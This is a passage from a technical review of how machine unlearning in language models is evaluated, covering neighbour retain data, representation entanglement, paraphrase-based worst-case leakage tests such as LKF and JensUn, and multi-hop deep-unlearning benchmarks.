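Bushipaka and colleagues compared direct and indirect neighbours as retain data. They used 20 little-known people from an existing Wikipedia dataset as targets, because they consider RWKU's celebrities too widely documented to represent realistic requests. The direct neighbours came from links on each target's page. For indirect neighbours, a Llama model named six people in each target's profession.

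With both gradient difference and NPO, the model forgot less when the retain data contained indirect neighbours than when it contained direct ones, which Bushipaka and colleagues had not expected. Less training on the forget questions is unlikely to explain this, because there were more questions about indirect neighbours and the procedure repeated the forget questions until it had used all the retain data. Perhaps biographies of similar people teach the model to keep answering the kind of question it is supposed to stop answering. Bushipaka and colleagues conclude that relying on one kind of neighbour is a mistake and recommend a mixture.

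They also compared ways of pairing forget and retain questions during training. A common method pairs each forget question with one retain question. With 98 forget questions, 1,801 retain questions and four passes, random pairing uses at most 392 retain questions, or 22%. The problem is milder in TOFU. When the task is to forget 400 questions, five passes use at most 2,000 of the 3,600 retain questions.

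Bushipaka and colleagues report that one-to-one pairing works badly. The alternative, cycling through all the retain questions, repeats each forget question about 18 times per pass, so part of its advantage may come from more unlearning. Their own scheme, which pairs each person's forget questions with that person's neighbours, uses a similar number of updates to ordinary cycling, so comparing those two is fairer. They found their scheme more stable.

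The test of direct neighbours is cautious about what it expects a model to retain. For each answer in the forget set, a language model wrote three basic questions about that answer alone. If the model being tested had to forget that the bookseller Adrienne Monnier is connected with Paris, the questions were about Paris and did not mention her. Such questions avoid the ambiguity of asking who taught whom, but basic facts about Paris are among the facts an unlearning method is least likely to damage.

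### Contracts between invented companies

For *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built PISTOL, a dataset that let them control how many connections a target has, which is impossible with real people. (This is a different group from Qiu, Tan and colleagues, who wrote the survey.) The dataset is a graph in which each node is an invented company or person and each edge is a sales or employment contract between two of them. Each contract has 20 randomly generated details, such as an address or a signing date, with one question about each. The task is to forget one contract, so the target is a set of facts about a relationship, and the model should still know both parties.

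TOFU proved unsuitable for this purpose. Qiu and colleagues compared forgetting American authors, of whom TOFU has nine, with forgetting authors who were each the only one from their country, and found little difference. Replacing half of an author's questions with new ones about friendships and collaborations with other authors increased the difference only slightly.

In their first graph, company A has eight contracts, company B has seven and company C has one. They define the connectivity of a contract as the number of contracts held by its two parties, minus one so that the shared contract is not counted twice. The contract between A and B therefore scores 14, and the one between A and C scores 8. They combine forgetting and retention in a deviation score, where lower is better:

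deviation = 100 × √(forget score² + (1 − retain score)²)

With gradient difference on Llama2-7B, the model kept a forget score of 0.654 for the A–B contract and 0.283 for the A–C contract. The retain scores were 0.944 and 0.920, so the deviations were 65.6 and 29.4. The A–B contract had the higher deviation in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and method. (Qiu and colleagues call the difference consistent, but gradient ascent with a KL term on Mistral-7B went the other way.)

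Connectivity may be only part of the reason. Company C has no other contract, so its name appears only in the text to be forgotten. A method can therefore suppress everything that mentions C without harming the retained contracts, much as a name filter does on TOFU. This shortcut doesn't work for the A–B contract, because both names also appear in contracts the model must keep.

Their second dataset reduces this problem. It has three groups of ten companies. The groups have 9, 21 and 45 sales contracts respectively, and in the last group every pair of companies has a contract. Each cell below gives the forget score, then the retain score, after gradient ascent on one randomly chosen contract, averaged over three runs.

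| Model | 9 contracts | 21 contracts | 45 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.43, 0.99 | 0.47, 1.00 | 0.58, 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.27, 0.94 | 0.38, 0.98 | 0.40, 0.96 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.29, 0.89 | 0.36, 0.94 | 0.41, 0.94 |

The models forgot less in the denser groups, but they did not lose more of the retained contracts. The retain score was higher for the densest group than for the sparsest with every method and model except NPO on Llama2-7B. There, the entries for the two groups are identical down to their error margins, probably because of a copying mistake. Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate for every group. With a higher rate, the models might have forgotten more in the denser groups but also lost more of the retained contracts. Each company in the densest group also appears in nine contracts, so the experiment does not separate the effect of connection from that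 of repetition.

Scores also fell on contracts with no link to the target, especially those of the same kind. After Llama2-7B forgot a sales contract through gradient ascent, it scored 0.77 on a sales contract in a separate part of the graph and 0.96 on an employment contract there. When it forgot an employment contract instead, it scored 0.95 on the sales contract and 0.74 on the employment contract. This pattern held in 26 of 30 comparisons. Contracts of the same kind also share question templates, so either the subject or the wording could explain the pattern.

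### Entanglement inside the model

Links between facts in the data presumably matter because the model represents those facts in overlapping ways. Researchers call this overlap "entanglement". Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measured how much the model's internal representations of the forget and retain examples overlapped before unlearning. Every method they tested did worse when the two sets were more entangled, and some got worse by much more than others. But they varied entanglement by choosing different examples, so other differences between the examples might have contributed.

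Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model while keeping the data and methods fixed. They trained six small models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. Biology articles were the text to forget. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an adjacent group used only for testing. Most of the remaining articles were text to retain.

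To separate biology from other knowledge, they reserved a small set of weights in every layer. During part of the training, biology articles could change only those weights, and the model processed a random tenth of the other articles with those weights switched off. The six models used this procedure for 0% to 100% of their training steps. Biology grew more separate as that share increased, according to three measures of the distance between representations, and the largest change was between 40% and 60%.

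Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods and compared the damage at the same level of forgetting, measured by the rise in prediction error on biology text. With a weighted form of gradient ascent and with RMU, the rise in error on retained text was about four times smaller in the most disentangled models than in the ordinarily trained model. With the third method, which pushes all the weights away from their original values, the rise was 1.3 times smaller, a difference within the margin of error.

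Gradient ascent again produced the fourfold difference for the adjacent articles, which are closer to what an evaluator would call neighbours. RMU showed no clear order, perhaps because it did so little damage that differences were hard to detect.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed more than entanglement. The procedure was originally designed to confine a subject to chosen weights, so an obvious alternative explanation is where the knowledge is stored. The experiment also measured prediction error on whole articles rather than answers to questions about individual entities. Even so, the same method, with the same forget and retain data, did four times as much damage to one model as to another. A neighbour score from one model may therefore poorly predict the method's effect on another.

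Some methods try to repair such damage directly. In *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide the retained examples into those close to the forget set and the rest. Their method first raises the error on the forget examples while protecting only the less related retained ones. It then restores accuracy on the close examples, using only updates that should leave the forget error unchanged. Because the average error can stay high even as the model starts getting some forget examples right again, they also penalize changes in how the error is distributed across those examples, and prove a bound on how accurate the model can become on them. They test the method on classification, where labels determine which examples are close and what the correct output is. Using it on questions about people would first require someone to decide which retained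 questions count as close.

### The dispute over RWKU's neighbours

Thaker and colleagues object that RWKU's goal may be impossible to meet. Models are supposed to score low on forget questions and high on neighbour questions after unlearning, which assumes that the two groups don't overlap. But without a forget corpus, we can't determine how much knowledge of the neighbours should also disappear. They note that neither the methods tested with RWKU nor later work does well on both groups at once.

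This failure is weak evidence of a conflict, since poor methods would produce it too. Thaker and colleagues say only that the goals may be impossible to meet together. But even a small error in the boundary would change how good the scores look. The original LLaMA3-8B scored 90.7 on all the neighbour questions. Suppose a tenth of them could be answered only with knowledge of the target, and a model without that knowledge scored zero on them. A perfectly unlearned model would then score about 82, so gradient ascent's 79.0 would be close to ideal.

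One reply is that the model should forget specific facts rather than whole entities. In Bushipaka and colleagues' example, the model should lose the connection between the historian Benedetto Varchi and Florence, where he was born, but keep everything else it knows about the city. Jin and colleagues' King example works the same way, because who wrote *The Shining* and who was cast in the film are different facts. If no neighbour question asks for a fact on the forget list, a model can forget everything on the list and still answer the neighbour questions. For example, an unaltered model behind a filter that recognised each forget question would meet both goals.

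A fact-level boundary removes the contradiction between the questions but doesn't fully answer Thaker and colleagues. If the standard is a retrained model, the right neighbour score depends on which documents were left out of training. A model trained without any page that mentions King would have read less about the film and might well not know who played Torrance. With a fact-level boundary, the goal is instead for the model to lose the listed facts and nothing else. This may be the better goal for a privacy request, but the evaluator has to choose it openly and can no longer appeal to what a retrained model would know. The list must also cover each relation in both directions, or asking about Reyl's pupils will reveal what asking about Marlow's teacher does not. A list alone also doesn't solve the problem of other facts that let someone infer the answer.

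### Interpreting a drop on neighbour questions

Suppose an evaluator asks 40 questions about Jonas, Reyl and Bergen, and the model answers 36 correctly before unlearning and 26 afterwards. The evaluator should first check whether the ten lost answers involve Marlow. If five of them name her as Jonas's sister or Reyl's pupil, and the target is everything about her, the model was right to lose those five and the evaluator wrongly treated them as retain questions. If the target is only her birthplace, losing those five answers counts as damage.

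The other five do not involve her. The evaluator can ask for the same facts in another form, such as a sentence with a blank. If the model then answers two correctly, it still has that knowledge but was refusing or failing to express it. That matters to users, but it needs a different fix. Indirect neighbours can help explain the remaining three. If the model has lost just as many answers about cellists and towns unconnected to Marlow, her links to Jonas and Reyl probably did not cause the loss.

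Even then, whether a lost answer counts as an error can depend on the purpose of the request. One of the three lost answers might be the year Reyl retired, which only the magazine profile mentioned. Losing it is correct if the company promised to remove the profile's influence, but it is over-forgetting if the company promised to forget only Marlow.

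## Paraphrased questions and knowledge tied to one wording

A forget test that repeats the training question measures only whether the model has lost one answer to one wording. Gradient ascent on "Where was Edda Marlow born?" lowers the probability of "Bergen" after that wording, but answers to other questions about her birthplace change only if the effect spreads to them. The model has lost the fact only if it no longer produces "Bergen" in response to any of those questions either.

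Paraphrase probes test a sample of the other questions that ask for the same fact. The result depends on which wordings the evaluator picks and whether the evaluator counts one correct answer among many as a leak.

### What TOFU rewords

TOFU tests forgetting with the same questions it uses in training, word for word. Maini and colleagues warn that an algorithm may change a model's output only around a particular query, but their benchmark rewords only the answers. Its truth ratio compares one GPT-4 paraphrase of each correct answer with five false answers of similar form, all placed after the original question.

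This checks whether the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than a false one when both are worded differently from the memorised sentence. For Marlow, it might compare "The cellist comes from Bergen" with "The cellist comes from Oslo". The question is always "Where was Edda Marlow born?", so the check can't show whether a reworded question would bring out the answer.

A single paraphrase also covers only one of the possible ways to word an answer. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that TOFU's forget quality depends significantly on whether the evaluator uses the original or the paraphrased answers. An unlearned model can therefore resemble the retrained model on one wording of the answers but differ from it on another.

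*Replay What Matters* (2026) still scores models on TOFU with ROUGE-L, the truth ratio and forget quality. It takes the geometric mean of the false answers' probabilities, whereas Maini and colleagues used the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so the newer formula can give the same model a lower truth ratio.

### Early tests that changed the format

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) argues that the familiarity grades in *Who's Harry Potter?* may have been particularly friendly to Eldan and Russinovich's method, and proposes eight other tests:

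- questions in other languages
- jailbreak prompts, which try to get round a refusal
- relearning from information in the prompt
- relearning through fine-tuning
- downstream tasks that draw on the knowledge
- a search for latent knowledge inside the model
- a comparison with a model that only has an instruction to act as if it had forgotten
- side effects on similar subjects

The list does not include ordinary English rewording, though translation is similar. Translating a question changes nearly every word except the names, but the question still asks for the same fact. If the model fails, it may be weak in that language, so the evaluator needs the original model's score on the same translation.

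Later in 2024, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* tested RMU and another method, LLMU, and reported that simple changes to the prompt raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750%. That figure is relative, so a rise from 2% to 37% would produce it. Still, if a method had removed the knowledge, changing the prompt should not have raised accuracy that much.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that evaluators should add open questions to multiple-choice tests, because multiple-choice scores don't fully capture how well refusal-based methods work. A model that has learned to answer open questions with "I don't know" may still pick the right letter from a list of options.

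### A dataset for testing every wording

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter rule, under which a fact counts as forgotten only if no paraphrase of the question reveals it. The paper also introduces an unlearning method, JensUn, and a dataset, Lesser-Known Facts (LKF), which the revised version renames Less Prominent Facts. Researchers in knowledge editing were already using paraphrase tests to check that a new answer holds under other wordings.

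LKF has 100 forget questions about five historical events: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas. One question asks how many seconds into its flight Challenger broke apart (73). The 500 retain questions cover related events, with 400 for training and 100 for testing. The training and test retain questions cover different events. For example, Apollo 11 appears in training and Apollo 17 in the test.

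Singh and colleagues wanted answers that a model could not easily guess. Many TOFU questions have yes-or-no answers, and a model that guessed independently on 15 paraphrases would almost certainly guess correctly at least once. If any correct answer counted as a leak, a model that knew nothing would then fail the test.

Three small language models each wrote five paraphrases of every forget question. The researchers tested the model on each paraphrase twice, once alone and once after three retain questions with their answers, which encourage the model to answer instead of refusing. This gave 30 prompts per fact. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, judged whether each response contained the correct answer.

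### Average and worst-case leakage

Let I(i, j) be 1 if the model reveals fact i under wording j, and 0 otherwise. With N facts and m wordings of each:

average leakage = (1 / Nm) × sum of I(i, j) over all facts and wordings

worst-case leakage = (1 / N) × sum over facts of the largest I(i, j) for that fact

The choice between them can decide whether a method appears to work. If each of 15 paraphrases independently has a 5% chance of revealing a fact, average leakage is 5%. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. But an average of 5% is compatible with very different patterns:

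| Pattern of leaks across 15 wordings | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of facts leak under every wording | 5% | 5% |
| Every fact has an independent 5% chance under each wording | 5% | 54% |
| 75% of facts leak under exactly one wording | 5% | 75% |

In the top row, the method failed completely on a few facts and succeeded on the rest. In the bottom row, it left a way to retrieve most of the facts. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by reporting both scores, but not by reporting the average alone.

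Real paraphrases are not independent, because they test the same fact and usually contain the same name. A model that lacks the fact will fail them all, and one that has learned it well will usually get them all right. Language models also tend to reword questions in similar ways, so several of the 15 may differ by only a word or two.

LKF's results show how strong this dependence can be. Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered about 45% of the forget questions in their original wording. If each of the 15 paraphrases had an independent 45% chance of revealing each fact, together they would have revealed almost all the facts. They revealed 71%, about what two independent attempts would give (1 − 0.55² = 70%). Adding the prompts that begin with retain questions raised the figure to 76%. Singh and colleagues also tried fill-in-the-blank questions and hints containing the start of the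 answer, but these added at most one percentage point for any model.

Worst-case leakage can rise but not fall as an evaluator adds wordings. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of leaking the answer, worst-case leakage would be 37% with nine paraphrases and 54% with fifteen, even though the model is the same. Scores from tests with different numbers of paraphrases are therefore not comparable. When answers are randomly sampled, some of the rise may come from extra attempts rather than new wording, so repeating the original question 15 times would be a useful control.

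The choice between the worst-case and average score also depends on what the company has promised. If Marlow wants nobody to learn her birthplace from the model, a single wording that reveals it is a failure, so the worst case is the relevant score. The average is more useful for estimating how often ordinary users will see the answer, provided the paraphrases resemble the questions they ask.

The judge's errors matter more under the stricter rule. If the judge wrongly reported a leak in 1% of responses, and these errors were independent, 26% of facts would have at least one false leak across 30 responses. Six people who reviewed 360 of Gemini's verdicts largely agreed with them, though they saw each verdict before giving their own. Switching to a newer judge changed the scores by at most one point.

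### JensUn's results

JensUn trains the model to answer forget questions with "No idea", while keeping its predictions on retain questions close to the original model's. It measures both differences with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q, with M as their average:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Unlike KL, the Jensen-Shannon divergence has an upper limit, log 2. It also makes the first updates gentler. Suppose the model gives probability q to the next token of "No idea". The size of the training signal, summed over the model's output scores, is:

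- with KL: 2(1 − q)
- with the Jensen-Shannon divergence: q(1 − q) log((1 + q) / q)

At q = 0.001, these are about 2 and 0.007. The retain loss provides no signal at the start of training because the model still matches the original exactly, so a large early forget update can damage the model before the retain loss has any effect.

Singh and colleagues compared the methods on LKF after training with five extra paraphrases of each question. In the table, win rate measures general response quality against the original model, where 0.5 means equal quality. The last column gives worst-case leakage after further training on 200 general-knowledge questions that do not overlap with LKF.

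| Method | Forget questions, worst case (%) | Retain questions, average (%) | Win rate | Worst case after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76 | 60.1 | 0.50 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | – |
| Gradient difference | 2 | 46.8 | 0.22 | 51 |
| KL version of JensUn | 1 | 51.3 | 0.36 | 40 |
| NPO | 6 | 44.8 | 0.27 | – |
| RMU | 12 | 59.1 | 0.37 | 14 |
| DPO | 32 | 54.3 | 0.42 | – |
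| SimNPO | 32 | 50.4 | 0.10 | – |
| JensUn | 0 | 56.0 | 0.48 | 3 |

JensUn has the best combination of scores, but the last column matters more for interpreting paraphrase probes. After unlearning with gradient difference, only 2% of facts were exposed when each was tested with 30 prompts, but training on unrelated questions then brought back half of the facts. A model with a nearly perfect worst-case score can therefore still contain knowledge that it cannot currently express.

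The model unlearned with JensUn also recovered more knowledge in a harder relearning test, where training on LKF's retain questions raised leakage from 0% to 23%. With twice as many unlearning steps, leakage rose only to 3%.

JensUn trains the model to refuse, so a score of zero could also mean that the model refuses anything resembling the forget questions. Singh and colleagues found refusals or broken refusal text in 4.2% of 4,000 responses to related retain questions, ranging from 0.5% on space missions to 9% on events related to the Cod Wars. But those questions came from the retain data, so the model had been trained to answer them. The fall from 60.1% to 56.0% on the separate test questions is better evidence that the damage was modest.

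Longer training seems to have made forgetting less dependent on wording. After five passes over the original questions alone, RMU's worst-case leakage was 43 points higher than the single-question test showed. After sixty passes, its worst-case leakage was only 19%. Singh and colleagues also compared sixty passes over the original questions with ten passes over the questions and five paraphrases of each, the same amount of training. For every method except RMU, worst-case leakage differed by at most three points between the two. Adding paraphrases to training may therefore matter less than the total amount of unlearning, at least for short factual answers.

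The researchers then applied the rule to RWKU, with nine paraphrases per question. Leakage on ordinary questions rose from 0% to 22.1% for gradient difference and from 24.4% to 50.4% for NPO. Replacing ROUGE with the worst-case score hardly changed the ranking of methods.

They conclude that RWKU's own adversarial questions are weaker than their test. But they compare an average over single questions with the worst result from many prompts about each fact. Taking the worst result would by itself raise the second figure, so the comparison doesn't show that the new questions are individually harder.

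### Stress tests beyond paraphrase

A paraphrased question asks for a fact already on the forget list. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers broader unlearning goals. For example, a publisher who wants a novel removed may also expect the model to get worse at fan fiction based on it. The paper uses sentences instead of questions to test whether measures that show a text as forgotten also show related text as forgotten.

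They generate the related sentences with a procedure called Proximal Surrogate Generation:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget corpus.
2. Have the original model continue a sentence from that corpus.
3. Alter the continuation to move its embedding, the model's numerical representation of it, away from those of the forget sentences.
4. Have the model rephrase the result, favouring words that the fine-tuned copy finds probable. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.
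5. Keep the sentence only if it is fluent, far from the forget corpus and more probable under the fine-tuned copy than under the original model.

To meet the last condition, the gain in probability must be larger than the gain for at least a quarter of the real forget sentences. The required distance is 1.5 times the usual distance between a forget sentence and its 100 nearest neighbours in the corpus. About 100 surviving sentences are enough for a test.

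Jia and colleagues applied this to Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B. The forget corpora were a fantasy novel called Book X, a set of toxic comments and WMDP's biology texts. They used NPO and RMU on each combination, which produced 18 unlearned models, and scored every model with seven measures:

- Likelihood is the probability of the sentence.
- The zlib ratio adjusts likelihood for how easily the sentence compresses.
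- Min-K% and Min-K%++ estimate whether the sentence was in the training data.
- Memorisation measures how much of the sentence an optimised prompt can make the model reproduce.
- Orthogonalization estimates the weight change from unlearning, reverses it and measures likelihood again.
- Logit lens reads the model's predictions from an earlier layer.

The researchers call a measure inconsistent if its averages on the generated and original forget sentences differ by more than half a standard deviation. This happened in 77 of 126 comparisons (61.1%), and no measure was consistent in every setting. The table, counted from their results, shows how many differences went in each direction.

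| Forget corpus | Comparisons | Generated text looks less forgotten | Generated text looks more forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book X | 42 | 38 | 0 |
| Toxic comments | 42 | 15 | 2 |
| WMDP biology | 42 | 15 | 7 |
| All | 126 | 68 | 9 |

The evidence that these measures overstate forgetting is therefore strong for the novel but mixed elsewhere. Half a standard deviation is also a moderate difference. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen generated sentence would look less forgotten than a randomly chosen original one about 64% of the time.

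Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the models on twelve novels and the fan fiction based on them, then removed only Book X. A model retrained without Book X would still have been trained on the fan fiction about it, and might still recognize sentences about its characters. Some of the knowledge that seems to survive unlearning could therefore come from the fan fiction, which was not an unlearning target.

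There is no retrained model to settle this, and the main results cover only models after unlearning. The filters also select fluent sentences to which the original model already assigns fairly high probability, which could raise some scores regardless of the unlearning's effect. Fine-tuning on a novel teaches a model style as well as content, so a sentence can pass the filters without stating anything from the book. In one check, 87% of the generated sentences fell into the five largest topics of Book X, but those topics were based on word use, so this does not show that the sentences share facts with the book.

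The size of the effect also depends on the distance filter. When the researchers lowered the required distance to the usual spacing within the forget corpus, the differences for Llama-3 shrank, some nearly to zero. They intend the procedure to find cases where a measure fails, so passing it would not prove that a measure is sound.

Jia and colleagues concede that the unlearning methods may be responsible, since a method might suppress the exact sentences and leave related ones alone. The measured difference would then be real. They argue that a good measure should still reflect the worst result across both kinds of text. This mainly supports testing beyond the forget corpus, since the same formula can be misleading on one set of sentences and useful on another. They do not ask for such tests when the goal is to remove exact data points, such as personal information. Testing whether Marlow's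 birthplace was removed would still require paraphrase probes, but the model would not have to become worse at writing magazine profiles.

### Faults in the probes

A paraphrase can be worded so much like the original question that it repeats the same test. *SAUL* (2026) uses GPT-written paraphrases of TOFU questions and measures how closely they match the originals in wording and meaning. For the 400 forget questions, the average BLEU score, which measures shared short sequences of words, was 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1. ROUGE-L was 0.517, so much of the original wording remained in the same order. The average similarity in meaning, measured with sentence embeddings, was 0.929.

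Names probably account for some of the overlap, since Maini and colleagues asked GPT-4 to put the author's full name in every question. Any paraphrase that keeps the name also keeps the easiest cue for suppressing the answer. If a filter blocked every question containing the name, worst-case leakage on these paraphrases would be zero even though the model behind the filter was unchanged, however much the rest of the wording varied. At least some test questions should therefore identify the person by description, though answering them may require the model to combine facts.

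Two questions can be similar in meaning but have different answers. "Where was Edda Marlow born?" and "Where did Edda Marlow grow up?" are close, but she may have moved as a child. If so, a correct response to the second question no longer contains "Bergen", and the measured average leakage is too low. A paraphrase can also give the answer away, as in "Which Norwegian town, home of the Bergen Philharmonic, was Marlow born in?" One such paraphrase among 15 adds at most 6.7 percentage points to a fact's average leakage, but it turns a success into a failure under worst-case scoring.

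Singh and colleagues told their paraphrasing models to preserve the meaning and add no information. They checked the forget questions and answers by hand, but describe no such check for the paraphrases. An evaluator could give each paraphrase to a reader along with the magazine profile and see whether the answer is still "Bergen". Testing the paraphrases on a model that never saw the profile would help find any that give the answer away.

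Duplicate questions cause a different error by giving some facts more weight in the average. Suppose a test covers ten facts, with eleven nearly identical questions about one and a single question about each of the others. If the model reveals only the fact with eleven questions, average leakage over questions is 55%, although only 10% of the facts leaked. Averaging within each fact first would fix this. Under the worst-case rule, duplicates rarely change the score, but they make the test look more thorough than it is.

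Finally, a method may do well because its training paraphrases resemble those in the test. For LKF, Phi-4-mini wrote the training paraphrases, while Phi-3.5-mini, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B wrote the test paraphrases. Singh and colleagues describe the two sets as disjoint, but all four models received the same prompt, and a third of the test paraphrases came from the same model family as the training ones. This similarity probably doesn't explain JensUn's score of zero, because JensUn also scored zero without any training paraphrases. But it leaves open how JensUn would handle questions written by people or drawn from a differently designed test, such as the one SUITE later used to retest models trained on LKF.

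## Multi-hop questions and facts that can be inferred from what remains

A model that fails to answer any rewording of "Where was Edda Marlow born?" may still reach the answer by combining other facts. Multi-hop questions test for this. For example, a model can answer "Bergen" to "In which town was Jonas Marlow's twin sister born?" in two ways. It may identify the sister as Edda and recall her birthplace, which means it still stores the target fact. Or it may infer the target fact from retained ones, by recalling that Jonas was born in Bergen and concluding that his twin was too.

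If the model still stores the fact, the unlearning method failed. But if the model inferred it from the remaining facts, as a retrained model could, preventing the answer would also require removing another fact, such as Jonas's birthplace.

Multi-hop probes also differ in whether the target is a step in the reasoning or its conclusion. To answer "In which country was Edda Marlow born?", the model has to get from Marlow to Bergen and from Bergen to Norway, so the target is one of the steps. In the question about Jonas's twin, the target can be the conclusion, inferred entirely from other facts.

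### Facts, rules and removal sets

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give a formal account of targets that other facts imply. They write each fact as a triple and add logical rules, such as:

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

The deductive closure of a set of facts contains those facts and everything that follows from them under a set of rules, in one or more steps. For example, one rule concludes that Y is X's child if Z is X's husband and Y's father. Let K be the facts the model knew before unlearning and U the facts it lost. A method has deeply unlearned a target if the target is not in the deductive closure of K without U. If the model has lost the target but the remaining facts still imply it, the unlearning is superficial.

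Their example has three facts:

- T, the target: (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross)
- A: (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross)
- B: (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross)

With Camila as X, Wyatt as Y and Xavier as Z, the rule derives T from A and B, so T can still be derived if only T is removed. Removing either A or B as well blocks the derivation. Both {T, A} and {T, B} are minimal removal sets, because restoring either fact in a set makes T derivable again.

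Wu and colleagues' recall measure compares what the model lost with the minimal removal set U* that it matches best:

recall = the largest value of |U ∩ U*| / |U*| over all minimal removal sets

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows. Suppose the model began with ten facts, the three above and seven unrelated ones:

| Facts lost | Recall | Accuracy | Is the target still derivable? |
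|---|---|---|---|
| T | 50% | 100% | Yes |
| T and A | 100% | 100% | No |
| T, A and B | 100% | 87.5% | No |
| T, A and two unrelated facts | 100% | 75% | No |

If recall is below 100%, the target can still be derived, because any set of forgotten facts that blocked every derivation would contain a complete minimal set. A method with 80% recall has therefore made partial progress but has not yet succeeded.

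Real targets can have many removal sets, and finding the best match exactly may take too long, so Wu and colleagues generate sets at random. Their program finds each combination of facts that implies the target, marks one fact in each for removal, and repeats the process for the marked facts. It then restores every fact whose removal is unnecessary. For more than half the targets, it found between 6 and 17 minimal sets. It can miss the best match, in which case the reported recall is too low.

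The results also depend on the rules. Camila could be Wyatt's stepmother, so A and B make the target likely without proving it. Taken literally, two of the paper's ten rules for deriving a child would count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child. This may be a misprint, but a benchmark that used those rules would require removing facts that don't support the target.

### Results on invented families

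Wu and colleagues built a dataset called EDU-RELAT, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, plus 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models on it and then had each model forget one family relationship at a time, for 55 relationships in all. They varied the strength of each method to see how much other knowledge the model kept once recall reached at least 0.8:

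| Accuracy at recall of 0.8 or more | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vectors | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Every method lost more than a fifth of the other facts when forgetting one fact this deeply. The last row is so low because Eldan and Russinovich's method stopped at a low recall however strongly the researchers applied it. When they required an accuracy of at least 0.8, gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.75 on Llama2-7b and 0.73 on Llama3-8b. NPO reached 0.70 and 0.44, and task vectors reached 0.58 and 0.48. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone without much loss of accuracy.

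These methods trained only on the target fact, with no list of supporting facts to remove and no retain loss. They could reach high recall only through side effects on related facts, so the results are weak evidence about how a method would perform if given the supporting facts to remove. On the Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 0.8 of the biographical facts but only about 0.6 of the family relationships. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the relationships' closeness to the target. The relationship questions also used the same template as the target question, "Who is X to Y?", which could also explain the difference.

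The template also makes guessing easier. The question names both people and asks only for their relationship, which has eleven possible values. First names indicate sex and most children have their father's surname, so a model could sometimes guess a relationship it had unlearned.

Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models do better because they understand the connections between facts. The accuracy figures fit this, but task vectors reached recalls of 0.61 and 0.49 on the two small models, slightly higher than on the Llama models. The four models also come from three developers, so they differ in more than size.

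### Do related facts restore a target?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UIPE*, tested whether the presence of related facts makes a target harder to forget. To illustrate the problem, they describe a model that has forgotten a patient's diabetes but still knows that he needs regular insulin. For the experiment, they invented 12 people with ten attributes each, and wrote one question about each attribute and another about a related fact. They then used gradient ascent on three versions of Llama-2-7b-chat:

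- The first learned both sets of facts and unlearned only the targets.
- The second learned and unlearned only the targets.
- The third learned and unlearned both sets.

The version that kept the related facts out of unlearning still answered more of the target questions than the other two. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model reconstructed the targets. But related facts could also have strengthened the original memory of each attribute, and the test's direct questions can't distinguish a better-stored fact from a reconstructed one. The third version also unlearned twice as many questions.

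Another problem is that they describe the related facts as ones the model could infer from the targets, whereas reconstruction requires inferring the targets from the related facts. A fourth version of the model that had learned only the related facts would have shown how many targets a model can infer without ever storing them.

### Searching for supporting facts and severing them

A different group, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, proposes a method called DUMIC that tries to find the supporting facts and remove as few as possible. It has three steps:

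1. **Search.** Starting from the target's subject, ask the model for related facts and follow the people and things it mentions. A tool that decodes the model's intermediate layers suggests others that the answer left out. Continue until a path reaches the target's object.
2. **Select.** Have another model judge whether the facts on each path support the target, and keep only paths whose facts the original model knows.
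3. **Sever.** Find the cheapest set of facts that breaks every path, with the model's confidence in a fact as the cost of removing it.

For example, a model can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings because Arthur is the father of both, or because Molly is the mother of both. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 and 0.6 in the two facts about Arthur, and 0.8 and 0.7 in those about Molly. Removing the less certain fact in each pair blocks both inferences while removing the least total confidence, 1.3. Confidence is a rough guide to how much is lost by removing a fact, since an uncertain fact can still be useful.

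Wang and colleagues tested the method on two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base. They targeted the 100 known Harry Potter facts with the most supporting paths and compared three forget corpora: the targets alone, the targets plus all the supporting facts found, and the targets plus only the cut facts.

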